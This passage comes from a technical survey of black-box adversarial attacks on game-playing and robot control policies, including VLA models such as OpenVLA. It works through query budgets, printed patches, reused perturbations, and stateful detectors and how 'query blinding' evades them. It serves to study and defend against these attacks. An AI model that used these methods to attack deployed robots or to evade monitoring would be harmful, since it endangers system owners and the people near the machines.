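Vision-language-action models also turn images and instructions into robot actions, but they don't have to predict the future. Some represent each action as tokens, so a small change to the image may leave the output unchanged. Han and colleagues, whose printed patch was described earlier, attacked two such models, OpenVLA and π₀-FAST. Their attacker decodes the tokens into a movement and measures its squared distance from a target movement. It samples whole variants of the patch instead of making tiny changes, so some variants are likely to change the tokens.

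Han and colleagues optimise one patch over many camera frames and then reuse it. In each of the 200 optimisation steps, they query K variants of the patch on B frames, for a total of 200 × K × B queries. If K and B were both 10, for example, they would make 20,000 queries, all before the attack.

Their 86.0% success rate seems to include ordinary task failures, since 23.5% of runs on OpenVLA counted as successful attacks even with no patch in view. The optimised patch was most reliable on tasks that test spatial arrangements (100%) and least reliable on tasks with varied goals (68%).

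Other work on these models uses "black-box" more loosely. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) applies it to an attacker who sees discrete actions, continuous trajectories or scores, though these need very different attack methods. *SABER* (2026) treats the model as a black box but edits the written instruction, not the images, and learns from a reward given at the end of each run.

### What the owner gains by hiding outputs

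Withholding probabilities makes an attack on discrete actions slower. On ImageNet with ResNet-50 and a perturbation bound of 0.05, Square Attack needed an average of 73 queries using scores. HopSkipJump, using only labels, had a median perturbation of 0.057 after 1,000 queries, so it would still have failed on roughly half its images at that bound. The two tests used different sets of images, but a reasonable guess is that an attack using only labels needs more than ten times as many queries. The extra queries wouldn't stop an attacker who has a copy of the policy.

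Returning only a label doesn't stop attacks on services either. Brendel and colleagues fooled two of Clarifai's commercial image-recognition models, one for brands and one for celebrities, using only the name each returned. The attack worked less well than on ImageNet classifiers, and some of the images had slightly noticeable noise.

A robot's controller cannot withhold the action, because it has to send the action to the motors. The owner could still hide the action from everyone else, and an attacker would then have to measure the robot's movement.

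Rounding a robot's actions forces the attacker to use larger probes, as rounding probabilities does. If the torque in the example is rounded to one decimal, probing s₁ by 0.01 returns 0.2 both times, but probing it by 0.06 returns 0.3 and 0.1. Rounding also makes the robot less precise. The attack on token-based models shows that coarse actions can still give an attacker enough information.

Choosing actions at random seems more promising, because it directly disrupts the binary search. If the policy returns a wrong label 5% of the time, a search of eight queries has a 34% chance of at least one wrong answer, and an early wrong answer can send the search to the wrong part of the line. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits. Changing 5% of the labels at random raised HopSkipJump's median perturbation from 0.006 to 0.022, and changing 10% raised it to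 six times its original size.

Sending each query three times and taking the majority answer mostly undid the damage at 5% noise, but it tripled the number of queries. *PopSkipJump* instead estimates the noise near the boundary as it searches, then uses just enough queries to make the gradient estimate as accurate as it would be without noise. Its median perturbation stayed at 0.006 at both noise levels, and it used about 35% more queries than HopSkipJump. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that several published defences that randomise the input or the network gave almost no extra protection against decision-based attacks.

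Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give policies that sample their actions as an example of such noise. An attacker can repeat a query to one of these policies and use the frequency of each action to estimate the probabilities that the owner withheld. Estimating a probability near one half to within about 0.01 takes 2,500 queries. This doesn't work on a policy that always takes its most likely action, because it returns the same action every time.

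Estimating a slope from those frequencies takes many queries when the probe is small. In the three-input policy with z as the log-odds, moving s₁ by 0.01 in each direction gives probabilities of 0.555 and 0.545 for the first action. To measure that difference with a standard error of half its size, the attacker needs about 20,000 queries on each side. With a probe of 0.1, the probabilities are 0.599 and 0.500, and 200 queries on each side are enough. Because the attacker must be able to repeat an observation, sampling protects a live system much better than a copy.

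The owner of a robot could add noise to the torques for the same purpose, though *BadWAM* doesn't test this. In the example, where the torque is 0.20, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would hide the effect of a 0.01 probe on s₁ if the attacker made only one pair of queries. About 13 pairs would measure the effect with a standard error of half its size, and with a probe of 0.06, one pair would be enough. The noise would also typically make the robot's torques wrong by a quarter.

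## How many queries does a whole episode take, and how can the number be cut?

Most of the attacks described so far solve a new problem at every time step, so the number of queries grows with the length of the episode. The totals in the table are the per-frame counts multiplied by 500, the number of frames over which Pan and colleagues sum the reward, assuming one decision per frame. The last column uses the timing of Tekgul and Marchal's Atari experiments, where the games show 60 images a second and the policy chooses an action on every fourth image, or 15 times a second.

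| Attack | Queries per decision | Queries over 500 decisions | Queries per second of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full finite differences on one image | 14,112 | 7.1 million | 212,000 |
| Adaptive sampling, 40 rounds | About 3,530 | 1.8 million | 53,000 |
| Search with a limit of 400 queries | 400 | 200,000 | 6,000 |

At that rate, 500 decisions take 33 seconds. An undisturbed episode of Enduro ran for 16,634 steps, so computing full finite differences at every step would take about 235 million queries.

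### What a copy allows and a live system forbids

Seven million queries are feasible for an attacker who has a copy of a small policy. In Pong, images are 16.7 milliseconds apart, and Tekgul and Marchal subtract their DQN victim's response time to get 16.3 milliseconds of available time. The response therefore takes about 0.4 milliseconds. At that speed, 7.1 million queries sent one after another take about three quarters of an hour.

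Batching shortens this further, because a neural network can process many inputs at once. With full differences, the attacker knows all 14,112 probes for a frame in advance and can submit them together. As single-precision numbers, that many four-image stacks fill about 1.6 gigabytes, and the attacker can split them if the graphics card runs out of memory. Each round of adaptive sampling depends on the slopes found in the round before, so 40 rounds take 40 batches in sequence. SimBA decides whether to keep each change before trying the next, so its 400 queries run almost entirely one at a time. On a copy of the policy, full differences could therefore finish a frame sooner than SimBA, despite using about 35 times as many queries. The number of queries matters most when someone else is monitoring how many the attacker makes.

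A live system accepts one observation per decision, so the attacker gets 500 queries in 500 decisions. Collecting the 14,112 probes for a single frame would take almost 16 minutes of play. The frame changes during that time, so each probe would measure a different frame.

An attacker who searches on a copy while the live game runs has little time. The DQN in Tekgul and Marchal's tests could answer about 40 sequential queries in 16.3 milliseconds. Batching helps here too, but a search of 400 steps, each depending on the one before, is still too slow.

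### One perturbation for the rest of the episode

Consecutive frames of a game look alike, so a perturbation that works on one may work on the next. Pan and colleagues estimate the gradient on each of the first k frames, average the estimates, take one signed step, and add the resulting perturbation to every later frame. They also tried computing the perturbation from only a fifth of those k frames, chosen by the variance of the victim's action values, which is high when one steering command is worth far more than another.

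The table gives results on the driving simulator TORCS. Each query count is 14,112 times the number of frames that supply gradients. Choosing frames by variance adds one query for each of the first k frames.

| Frames that supply the gradient | Queries | Reward at ε = 0.05 | Reward at ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 571.4 | 571.4 |
| Every frame, with a new perturbation each time | 7.1 million | 11.9 | 14.9 |
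| First 10 | 141,120 | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| First 60 | 846,720 | 27.4 | 24.6 |
| 2 of the first 10, largest variance | 28,224 | 400.8 | 386.6 |
| 2 of the first 10, smallest variance | 28,224 | 571.6 | 525.5 |
| 12 of the first 60, largest variance | 169,344 | 30.3 | 22.6 |
| 12 of the first 60, smallest variance | 169,344 | 302.5 | 271.7 |

A single perturbation computed from the first ten frames did as much damage as a new one for every frame, with a fiftieth of the queries. Using 60 frames looks slightly worse, but the car earns reward undisturbed while the attacker collects them. The pattern is the same with exact gradients, where the reward at the smaller bound was 8.6 using ten frames and 22.6 using 60.

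Choosing high-variance frames clearly worked better than choosing low-variance ones. But averaging the first ten frames took fewer queries than choosing the 12 highest-variance frames out of 60, let the attack start 50 frames earlier, and left the car with less reward. Pan and colleagues did not test 12 frames drawn at random from the 60, so the benefit of choosing high-variance frames over random ones is unknown.

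They cut the cost again by estimating the 12 gradients with adaptive sampling.

| Sampling rounds per frame | Queries for 12 frames | Reward at ε = 0.05 | Reward at ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 15,000 | 492.2 | 433.2 |
| 20 | About 25,000 | 483.0 | 391.2 |
| 40 | About 42,000 | 334.4 | 136.7 |
| 100 | About 71,000 | 28.7 | 28.2 |

The last row shows the successful attack on TORCS that used the fewest queries, about 5,900 on each of 12 frames. The total of about 71,000 is a hundredth of what full differences use over 500 frames. With fewer rounds the attack mostly fails, even though 40 rounds were enough when the attacker computed a new perturbation for each frame. A likely reason is that ten rounds measure about 9% of the pixels, so across 12 frames the attacker measures a typical pixel about once. The measured slope reflects one moment of the drive and may have the wrong sign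 for later ones. An attack that computes a new perturbation for each frame doesn't need its slopes to hold for later frames.

On the other tasks, Pan and colleagues report only the version with 12 frames and 100 rounds:

- On Pong, reward fell from 6 to −9, compared with −13 for per-frame differences.
- On Enduro, it fell from 43 to 27 at the smaller bound and to 11 at the larger one, while per-frame differences reached 2 at both.
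- On Hopper, the reused perturbation did nearly as much damage as the per-frame attack.
- On HalfCheetah at ε = 0.005 it did nothing. The reward was 8,263.6, against 8,257.1 without an attack. At 0.01 it fell to 1,498.4.

The HalfCheetah failure probably has more to do with the bound than with reuse, since per-frame differences also did little at a bound of 0.005. Adaptive sampling is pointless for the robots because they have so few inputs. Full differences on 12 HalfCheetah frames take only 408 queries.

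Enduro seems to need more frames. In the 2019 version, Pan and colleagues found that perturbations based on the first 160 frames worked better on Enduro than those based on 10 or 60, while 10 were enough on Pong. A fifth of 160 is 32 frames, which would take about 190,000 queries at 100 rounds. The attacker would also have to know the right k beforehand, which Pan and colleagues found by trying several values and comparing the rewards.

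### Computing the perturbation before the game starts

Pan and colleagues rate this attack as real-time, but they don't count the pause after frame k, when the attacker has to finish computing the gradients. Tekgul and Marchal timed the white-box version on Pong and found that it took 5.3 seconds against a DQN and about 7 seconds against policies trained with PPO and A2C. On average across the three, the agent makes 102 decisions before the perturbation is ready. The implementation may account for much of the delay, since a gradient attack on a single state took only 1.3 milliseconds in the same tests. But an attacker who had to send 141,120 queries in sequence, at 0.4 milliseconds each, would wait almost a minute.

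Tekgul and Marchal compute the perturbation from a recorded episode, before the attacked episode begins. Adding it to an image then takes 0.027 milliseconds. They tried three such attacks on nine Atari policies. With a bound of 0.01, the attacks left eight policies with almost none of their return. The exception was a PPO policy on Freeway.

One of the three attacks uses a separate perturbation for each of the four images in the stack, and another adds the same one to all four. If stacks overlap, each image is used in four decisions, in a different position each time. An attacker who can't write to the policy's memory can't change the perturbation as the image moves, so a perturbation made for one position is in the wrong position at the next decision. Adding the same perturbation to every image avoids this, but it took longer to compute (138 seconds for the DQN on Pong, against 36) and needed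 a slightly larger bound.

These attacks use the victim's weights. Tekgul and Marchal propose extending them to black-box victims by first training an imitation of the policy. The offline perturbation has since become common, still computed with exact gradients. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) applies it to policies that learn by copying demonstrations, and *CIVA* (2026) uses it as a baseline against agents that act on images and learn a model of their environment.

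Query access would suit this kind of attack well. The attacker wants the average gradient over many recorded frames, so it doesn't need to measure any one frame thoroughly and could use a different frame for every random direction, with two queries each. The 71,000 queries of the TORCS attack would cover about 35,500 directions. If all frames had the same gradient, the formula for random directions would give a cosine of about 0.91 between the estimate and that gradient. Real frames differ, so the cosine would be lower, but 71,000 queries are enough to make the test worthwhile.

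The other way to make queries in advance is to train a generator, as in Huang, Jin and colleagues' *SEBA*. The trained generator needs no victim queries during the attack. Each of the 20 training rounds trains a critic, which estimates the victim's future reward under attack, for 5,000 steps and then the generator for 5,000 steps. Each training step needs the victim's action on at least one perturbed image, so training takes at least 200,000 queries. SimBA, at 400 queries per attack step, uses that many in 500 steps. The generator therefore uses fewer queries overall only if the attacker plans a long attack or many attacks.

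*SEBA* also trains a world model, a network that predicts the next image and reward, and uses it to simulate four steps for every real one. This reduces the number of steps in the real environment but doesn't reduce victim queries in the same way, because the victim still has to choose an action for each simulated image.

### Attacking only the frames where the policy is confident

An attacker can also leave most frames alone. Qu and colleagues choose frames by the entropy of the victim's action probabilities,

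ζ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ / log m,

where m is the number of actions. The measure is 1 when all actions are equally likely and close to 0 when the policy is nearly certain. The attack runs only on frames where ζ is below a threshold. On Pong, the low values came when the ball was near the paddle and the high ones when it was far away, which fits the idea that a policy is most certain when the choice matters.

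On Breakout, a one-pixel attack on an average of six out of about 535 frames cut the DQN policy's score from 224 to 13.7. A PPO policy lost much of its reward after 27 attacked frames. With 400 queries for each attacked frame and one query on every frame to read the entropy, the DQN attack takes at most about 2,900 queries. Attacking all 535 frames could take 214,000.

Breakout is an easy game for this kind of attack because the player has five lives and loses one with each missed ball, so six well-timed mistakes are about one per life. A policy that can recover from a mistake should take more mistakes to defeat. Qu and colleagues also don't report results for six randomly chosen frames, so their experiment shows how few frames are enough but not how much the entropy rule contributes.

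Entropy is an unreliable way to choose frames when the victim is a DQN. In the invented Pong example from the first section, the action probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 give ζ = 0.68. The action values 0.82, 0.79 and 0.31 become 0.39, 0.38 and 0.23 after a softmax, which gives ζ = 0.98. That suggests almost no preference among the moves, although the network rates "down" far below the other two. Multiplying all the values by ten would lower ζ without changing the policy's choices. A fixed threshold therefore selects very different numbers of frames for different victims. Qu and colleagues found that DQN policies on Pong and Seaquest kept their scores until the threshold came close to 1, and they attribute this to the attack reaching far fewer frames.

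Choosing confident frames can also make each attack harder. If the policy gives its preferred action a probability of 0.95, the margin starts at −0.90 or lower, and the search has to raise it to zero to change the action. This uses up some of the queries the attacker saved by skipping other frames.

### Does a wide spread of action values mark the best frames?

Pan and colleagues offer a proof for attacking the frames where the action values vary most. Their Corollary 3 claims that if the variance of the action values at step t₁ is at least as large as at step t₂, then altering the observation at t₁ leaves the victim with an expected return no higher than altering it at t₂. The full proof is in the 2019 version.

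It starts from a sound identity. If the attack changes the victim's action at step t from a to â, and the victim plays normally afterwards, the discounted return falls by

γᵗ [Q(s_t, a) − Q(s_t, â)].

Pan and colleagues get from this loss to the variance by assuming that the state with the larger variance also has the larger range (the distance between its best and worst action values), which isn't always true. With four actions, the values (1, 1, 0, 0) have a variance of 0.33 and a range of 1, while (1.1, 0.55, 0.55, 0) have a variance of 0.20 and a range of 1.1. If the second state comes one step after the first and γ is 0.99, forcing the worst action lowers the victim's return by 1.09 in the second state and by 1 in the first, both measured from the first step. An attacker following the corollary would still choose the first state because its variance is larger.

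The proof also requires the attack to cause a bad enough action. In the Pong example, the victim loses 0.51 when pushed from "up" to "down", but only 0.03 when pushed to "stay". A large range therefore doesn't help the attacker if the perturbation only makes the victim take the second-best action.

The corollary can also fail when the high-variance state comes later, because discounting shrinks the loss there. With γ = 0.99, a mistake 100 steps later must lose 2.7 times as much reward to count equally. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this in the proof, where they require the two steps to be close together or the later loss to be large enough. The corollary omits both conditions, so it is false as stated.

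Even a corrected proof would not justify how the paper uses the result. The result concerns a change to one observation, but the paper uses it to choose the frames from which to compute a perturbation for all later frames. Those should be frames whose gradients resemble the gradients of later frames, which is a different property. The TORCS results support the method better than the proof does. An attacker who wants to perturb single frames and can read action values doesn't need the variance, because it can compute the loss directly as the victim's best value minus the value of whichever action the perturbation can make the victim choose.

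### Starting from the previous solution

Qu and colleagues also use the similarity between frames to shorten the search itself. Their genetic algorithm normally starts from ten random candidates. In the warm-start version, one of the ten is the perturbation that worked best on the last attacked frame.

Qu and colleagues compared random starts with warm starts on four randomly chosen frames from each of the six games, with ten runs per frame. Warm starts generally found a successful perturbation much sooner. The paper names seven of the 24 frames on which random starts took far longer or never succeeded, while warm starts succeeded easily. Sometimes the old perturbation already changed the policy's action on the new frame, so the attack needed only one query.

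The average saving depends on how often the old perturbation still works. If it works on half the frames and a search takes 200 queries on the others, the attacker spends about 100 queries per frame on average. A single test, unlike a full search on a copy, would also fit between two frames of a live game.

Frame selection makes warm starts less useful because it leaves longer gaps between attacked frames. Six attacked frames out of 535 are on average about 90 frames apart, or six seconds at 15 decisions a second, and by then the ball and paddle have moved. The previous perturbation may still work if the moments when the policy is confident resemble one another, but the published comparison doesn't vary the gap between frames.

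### A printed patch on a small robot

An attacker who places a physical object in front of a camera has to reuse the same perturbation, because they can't reprint the object for each frame. Pan and colleagues tested such an object on an Anki Vector, a toy robot with a camera. They trained a DQN to drive the robot around a closed playground using the actions forward, left and right. The DQN earned 3 points for moving forward and lost 10 for a collision.

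The attacker chooses the action with the lowest value on the original camera image and looks for a picture that makes the policy take it. To keep the picture effective after printing, the attacker averages the loss over random rectangular masks, so that any part of the picture works alone, and over random changes in contrast, brightness and rotation. With ten masks and ten transformations, one evaluation of the loss takes 100 queries instead of one, and one central difference takes 200. Pan and colleagues estimated the gradients with adaptive sampling and don't report the total number of queries.

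They printed the picture, cut out a random part, mounted it in five places relative to the robot, and turned the robot through 50 viewing angles between −60 and 60 degrees.

| Position of the patch | White-box patch | Query-based patch |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 55% | 50% |
| Left | 33% | 29% |
| Right | 37% | 31% |
| Above | 42% | 33% |
| Below | 48% | 38% |

The query-based patch's success rate was 4 to 10 percentage points lower in every position. If each position had about 50 trials, the five-point gap in front of the robot is within sampling error, but the patch's lower success rate in all positions suggests a small real disadvantage. Several of the percentages don't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 50, so there may have been more than one trial per angle.

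The test did not include a plain printed patch for comparison. Any strange object in front of a camera may change what a policy does, and in Han and colleagues' simulated tests an ordinary patch with no attack scored 39.5%. The robot's policy has only three actions, so it could easily pick the target action by accident. The success rate was also measured at particular viewing angles, so it is a poor guide to how often the robot would crash during a drive.

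### Rate limits and query detection

An owner who offers a policy as an online service can limit queries and charge for them. Guo and colleagues paid $7.50 for 5,000 calls to Google's image-labelling service in 2019. At that price, full differences over 500 frames would cost about $10,600, the 71,000 queries of the reused TORCS perturbation about $107, and the six-frame attack on Breakout less than $5. At a limit of 1,000 queries an hour, the three attacks would take 294 days, three days and three hours respectively. Rate limits therefore stop attacks that need millions of queries but barely slow the other two, and an attacker can shorten the wait by using several accounts.

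The owner can also look for the attack in the queries, since an attacker tends to submit long runs of nearly identical inputs. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of past queries to detect these runs. In the procedure described in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), the detector stores the last k queries from a user and measures the average distance between a new query and the stored ones. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector records an attack and empties its store.

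Emptying the store limits the detector to at most one alarm for every k + 1 queries, so with k = 50 a full-difference estimate on one frame triggers at most 276 alarms in 14,112 queries. This is enough to ban one account, but *Blacklight* (2020) points out that a persistent attacker with several accounts can keep going. The *Blacklight* detector is designed to work at larger scale, and according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), it cut the success of leading black-box attacks to as little as 0%. Detectors of this type compare each query with every stored one and reject it, or ban the account, when any match is too close.

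That rule needs changing for a policy. People who use an image classifier mostly send unrelated pictures, but a game or a robot routinely sends near-duplicates, and a paused game sends exact copies. A detector that rejected close matches would therefore reject ordinary users. The number of near-copies is a better signal, because normal play produces only a few of each observation, while finite differences produce thousands. The one-query warm start would evade a detector that counts near-copies, and *BadWAM*'s 17 queries per plan might too.

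Chen and colleagues anticipated that attackers would adapt to detectors that rely on query history, and introduced "query blinding", a class of attacks designed to evade them. These attacks disguise each query so that it no longer resembles the others but still returns a useful answer. Against a policy, an attacker could do this by estimating a reusable perturbation with a different recorded frame for every random direction. Each frame would then appear only twice, in a stream of images that already looks like ordinary play.

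An attacker who has a copy of the policy can query it without the owner seeing, so query detectors don't help. The owner of a live system can still monitor the policy's behaviour. Tekgul and Marchal's detector learns from undisturbed episodes how likely each action is to follow another, and raises an alarm when an episode departs from that pattern for long enough. On Pong it detected all five attacks tested, without false alarms. On Freeway it was perfect in 12 of 15 combinations of attack and policy. It did worse on Breakout, where attacked games often ended before it had enough actions to work with.

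The detector assumes that the attacker perturbs the whole episode, as the attacks with reused perturbations do. Tekgul and Marchal acknowledge that an attacker could avoid detection by perturbing fewer frames, but they expect that to weaken the attack. On Breakout, however, Qu and colleagues needed to perturb only six frames for an effective attack.

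## Can an attacker work from episode return alone?

An attacker that sees only episode return doesn't need a proxy objective, because return is what it wants to lower. But return gives the attacker very little information about which perturbation to try next.

### One number for hundreds of decisions

An attacker who sees only the episode return can't tell which of 500 perturbed frames lowered it. To measure the effect of perturbing a single frame, the attacker has to play many episodes with that perturbation and many without it. If the return has a standard deviation of 100 points and the perturbation lowers it by 5, estimating that drop with a standard error of 2.5 points takes about 3,200 episodes of each kind.

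Returns vary because episodes start differently and some policies sample their actions. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), which measures each attack on Atari policies over 1,000 episodes, reports that an unattacked Breakout policy averaged 356 points with a standard deviation of 79. A DQN on Pong scored the maximum of 21 every time, so its returns vary only once an attack begins to work.

An attack can increase the variation in episode return. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, the simulated robot HalfCheetah earned an average return of 7,117 with a standard deviation of 98. Random noise on its sensors raised the standard deviation to 1,378. The number of episodes needed to measure an effect of a given size grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the attacker would need about 200 times as many.

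If the policy always takes its most likely action, a perturbation too small to change any action leaves the return unchanged, so the attacker can't tell from the return whether the perturbation was close to succeeding.

Some attackers never see the reward, because developers compute it to train the policy and a deployed controller doesn't need it. An Atari game shows its score on the screen, and HalfCheetah's reward depends mostly on forward speed, which an onlooker can measure. For other systems, the attacker has to invent a score, such as whether the robot fell over, and a score with only two possible values gives at most one bit of information per episode.

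### What the noise costs

The random-direction estimator from earlier also works on returns, and its cost is easy to derive. Let d numbers θ describe the perturbation, and let g be the gradient of the expected return with respect to θ. The attacker draws a random direction u, plays one episode with θ + δu and another with θ − δu, and divides the difference in return by 2δ. If each return has noise with standard deviation σ, the difference has variance 2σ², and dividing by 2δ leaves

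measured slope = u·g + noise with variance σ²/(2δ²).

Multiplying the slope by u turns it into an estimate of g. Since u has d entries with a mean square of 1, the noise in the estimate has an average squared length of dσ²/(2δ²). Averaging over q directions divides this by q. The noise is then as long as the gradient itself when

q = dσ² / (2δ²|g|²).

The quantity δ|g| is the typical change in return when the attacker moves the perturbation by δu. If σ = 100, about the spread of undisturbed HalfCheetah returns, and δ|g| = 20, the attacker needs 125 directions, or 250 episodes, to estimate the gradient for 10 parameters. For the 7,056 pixels of one game image, it needs 88,200 directions, or about 176,000 episodes. In both cases, the estimate has a cosine of about 0.69 with the true gradient, including the error from sampling random directions.

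The table uses the same σ and δ|g| for other kinds of perturbation. The last column is based on the 33 seconds that 500 decisions take on Atari.

| What the attacker adjusts | Parameters | Episodes per gradient estimate | Playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten numbers | 10 | 250 | 2.3 hours |
| 4 by 4 tiles on one image, reused every frame | 441 | 11,000 | 4 days |
| Every pixel of one image, reused every frame | 7,056 | 176,000 | 68 days |
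| A separate image for each of 500 frames | 3.5 million | 88 million | 93 years |

The third row amounts to 88 million queries to the victim for a single gradient estimate. That is about 12 times as many queries as full finite differences use to estimate a new gradient for each of 500 frames. The attacker can't strengthen the signal with larger probes because the perturbation has to stay within its bound.

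An attacker can make progress with less accurate estimates. If all 7,056 slopes have the same size, getting 60% of their signs right takes about 6,100 directions, or 12,200 episodes. By Shannon's capacity formula, one episode's return, with a typical signal of 20 and normally distributed noise of 100, carries at most ½ log₂(1 + 20²/100²), or about 0.028 bits. Knowing 7,056 random signs with 60% accuracy takes about 205 bits, so any method needs at least 7,200 episodes while its probes move the return by about 20. Once the attacker knows roughly which way the gradient points, it can aim its probes and get a stronger signal.

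An attacker with a simulator can reduce the noise by running both episodes of a pair with the same random seed. If the two returns have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference falls from 2σ² to 2σ²(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9, the number of episodes needed falls from 176,000 to 17,600. The correlation may not stay that high, because the two episodes diverge once the victim takes a different action in one of them. An attacker who keeps reusing a few seeds may also find a perturbation that works only on those seeds, and so has to check the result on new ones.

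If the simulator and the victim are both deterministic, a fixed seed removes the noise. The attacker still needs about 6,500 directions to reach the same cosine of 0.69, because of the dimension alone. In the flat regions, both episodes of a pair still have the same return.

### Fewer parameters and evolutionary search

According to the formula, an attacker with fewer parameters needs fewer episodes. The tiles in the table reduce the number of episodes by a factor of 16. If the return has the same slope for neighbouring pixels, a probe that shifts all the pixels in a tile by the same amount changes the return four times as much as one that shifts each pixel at random. This reduces the number of episodes by another factor of 16, to about 700.

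Unlike a fixed pattern, a network that maps each observation to a perturbation can respond to what happens in the episode. The attacker then optimises the network's weights instead of the perturbation. Evolution strategies do this with the random-direction estimator, using weights in place of pixels and a whole episode in place of each query. For HalfCheetah, a linear map from the 17 sensor readings to 17 perturbations has 289 weights, and one gradient estimate at the σ and δ|g| above takes about 7,200 episodes. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 6,417 parameters and needs about 160,000 episodes per estimate. In practice, an attacker would take many steps using much rougher estimates.

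Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simplified the attacker's task further by learning only when to attack. They used parameter-exploring policy gradients, an evolutionary method that keeps a probability distribution over the attacker's weights. It draws N sets of weights θₙ, plays an episode with each, and estimates the gradient with respect to the distribution's parameters ρ as

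(1/N) Σₙ ∇ log p(θₙ | ρ) · r(hₙ),

where r(hₙ) is the reward of the whole episode hₙ. If the distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation δ, then θₙ = μ + δuₙ, and the gradient for μ is the average of uₙ r(hₙ)/δ. The update therefore uses one number per episode. The attacker does see more than that, because it also records the states and the reward at every step.

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated robot arm, a vehicle that collects bananas, and a small self-driving car. The table gives the average reward. The white-box attack uses the victim's action values or probabilities to determine when to attack.

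| Task and victim | No attack | Random timing | Learned timing | White-box timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, DQN | 30.2 | 22.8 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Robot arm, A3C | 30.1 | 23.2 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Bananas, DQN | 12.1 | 10.8 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Bananas, A3C | 12.1 | 9.6 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| Car, DQN | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Car, A3C | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Learned timing did more damage than random timing in every row of the table, so whole-episode rewards were enough to learn which moments matter. But learning when to attack is much easier than finding a small perturbation of the image. At the chosen moments, the attack replaces the observation with zeros, applies a Gaussian filter, or adds a pattern computed from the victim's gradients with a bound of 0.3. Each number in the table averages over these three kinds of noise, so even the "black-box" results partly depend on white-box access. Yang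 and colleagues don't report how many episodes the attacker needed for training.

The learned attack also has a flawed objective, which defines the attacker's reward as the negative absolute value of the environment's reward. In the banana task, the victim earns +1 for a yellow banana and −1 for a blue one, so the attacker loses a point either way. Training should therefore favor making the victim collect nothing over making it collect only blue bananas. The learned attack did worst on the banana task relative to the white-box attack, although the flaw may not be the reason.

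None of the attacks described so far uses return alone to find a small perturbation of the observation itself. The estimates above are therefore calculations rather than experimental results, and real policies could be easier or harder to attack.

### Learning an attack from the reward at each step

An attacker who sees the reward at every step can measure a perturbation's effect in far fewer trials than one who sees only the episode return. Suppose a perturbation affects only the next 50 of an episode's 1,000 steps, and the random variation in reward is independent from step to step and has the same variance at each. The total reward over those 50 steps then has a twentieth of the return's variance, so the attacker needs a twentieth as many trials to measure the effect.

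Reinforcement learning algorithms exploit this kind of feedback, and an attacker can use them directly. In the state-adversarial Markov decision process from earlier, the adversary replaces the true state s with a false one before the agent acts. If the victim's policy π is fixed, the victim and its environment together form a new environment for the attacker. The attacker's action is the false observation ŝ, chosen from the allowed set B(s), and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* gives the equation for the victim's value V under the worst possible attack:

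V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any starting guess for V converges to the correct values. This attacker plans ahead because the last term, γV(s′), includes the harm that later perturbations can do from s′.

For a large problem, the attacker trains a neural network instead of solving the equation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* uses this loop:

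1. The attacker's network reads the true state and outputs a perturbation.
2. The attacker clips the perturbed state to the allowed range and passes it to the victim.
3. The victim acts, and the environment produces a reward r and a new state.
4. The attacker records the old state, its perturbation, the reward −r and the new state.
5. After a batch of steps, the attacker updates its network with PPO and starts again.

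Attacking from episode return alone takes one victim query per step and no gradients from the victim. The attacker doesn't need to see the victim's action.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) generalises the construction to attackers who can tamper with several things at once, including the victim's actions, and to victims with memory. It shows that the number of samples needed to learn the best attack grows only polynomially with the size of the attacker's decision problem. This bound helps an attacker when the problem has few states, but the number of possible game images is enormous. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) makes the same reduction to a single-player problem when the attacker controls an opponent in the game and does not tamper with the victim's observations.

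The method works well on simulated robots with short observations. The victims in the table are PPO policies. The action-change attack uses exact gradients to change the action as much as possible at each step. Each figure is the mean over 50 episodes.

| Robot | Sensor readings | ε | No attack | Largest action change | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 636 |
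| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 1,836 | −660 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 1,759 | −872 |

The learned attack had no access to the victim's weights but did more damage on every robot than the earlier attacks in the comparison. On HalfCheetah and Ant, the strongest earlier attack stopped the robot, while the learned attack made it move backwards.

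For each victim, the experimenters trained 100 to 200 learned attackers with different settings and reported the lowest reward. This favours lucky attackers, but not by enough to change the ranking. On Walker2d, the reported standard deviation of 516 over 50 episodes gives a standard error of 73, so the luckiest of 150 equally good attackers would look about 190 points better than it is. The learned attack's lead over the action-change attack is almost 1,800 points.

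The number of queries matters more to a real attacker. The victims trained for 2 million steps, or 10 million on Ant. The experimenters don't report how long each attacker trained, but if each trained as long as its victim, the whole search took 200 to 400 million queries per victim, or 1 to 2 billion on Ant. An attacker who chose good settings the first time would need a hundredth of that.

The same method fails on game images. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* trained it for 5 million frames against DQN victims on seven Atari games. The Pong victim still scored 20 out of 21, and the RoadRunner victim kept 43,615 of its 46,278 points. The attacker did no better against A2C victims after 10 million frames of training. The damage was about the same as from random noise.

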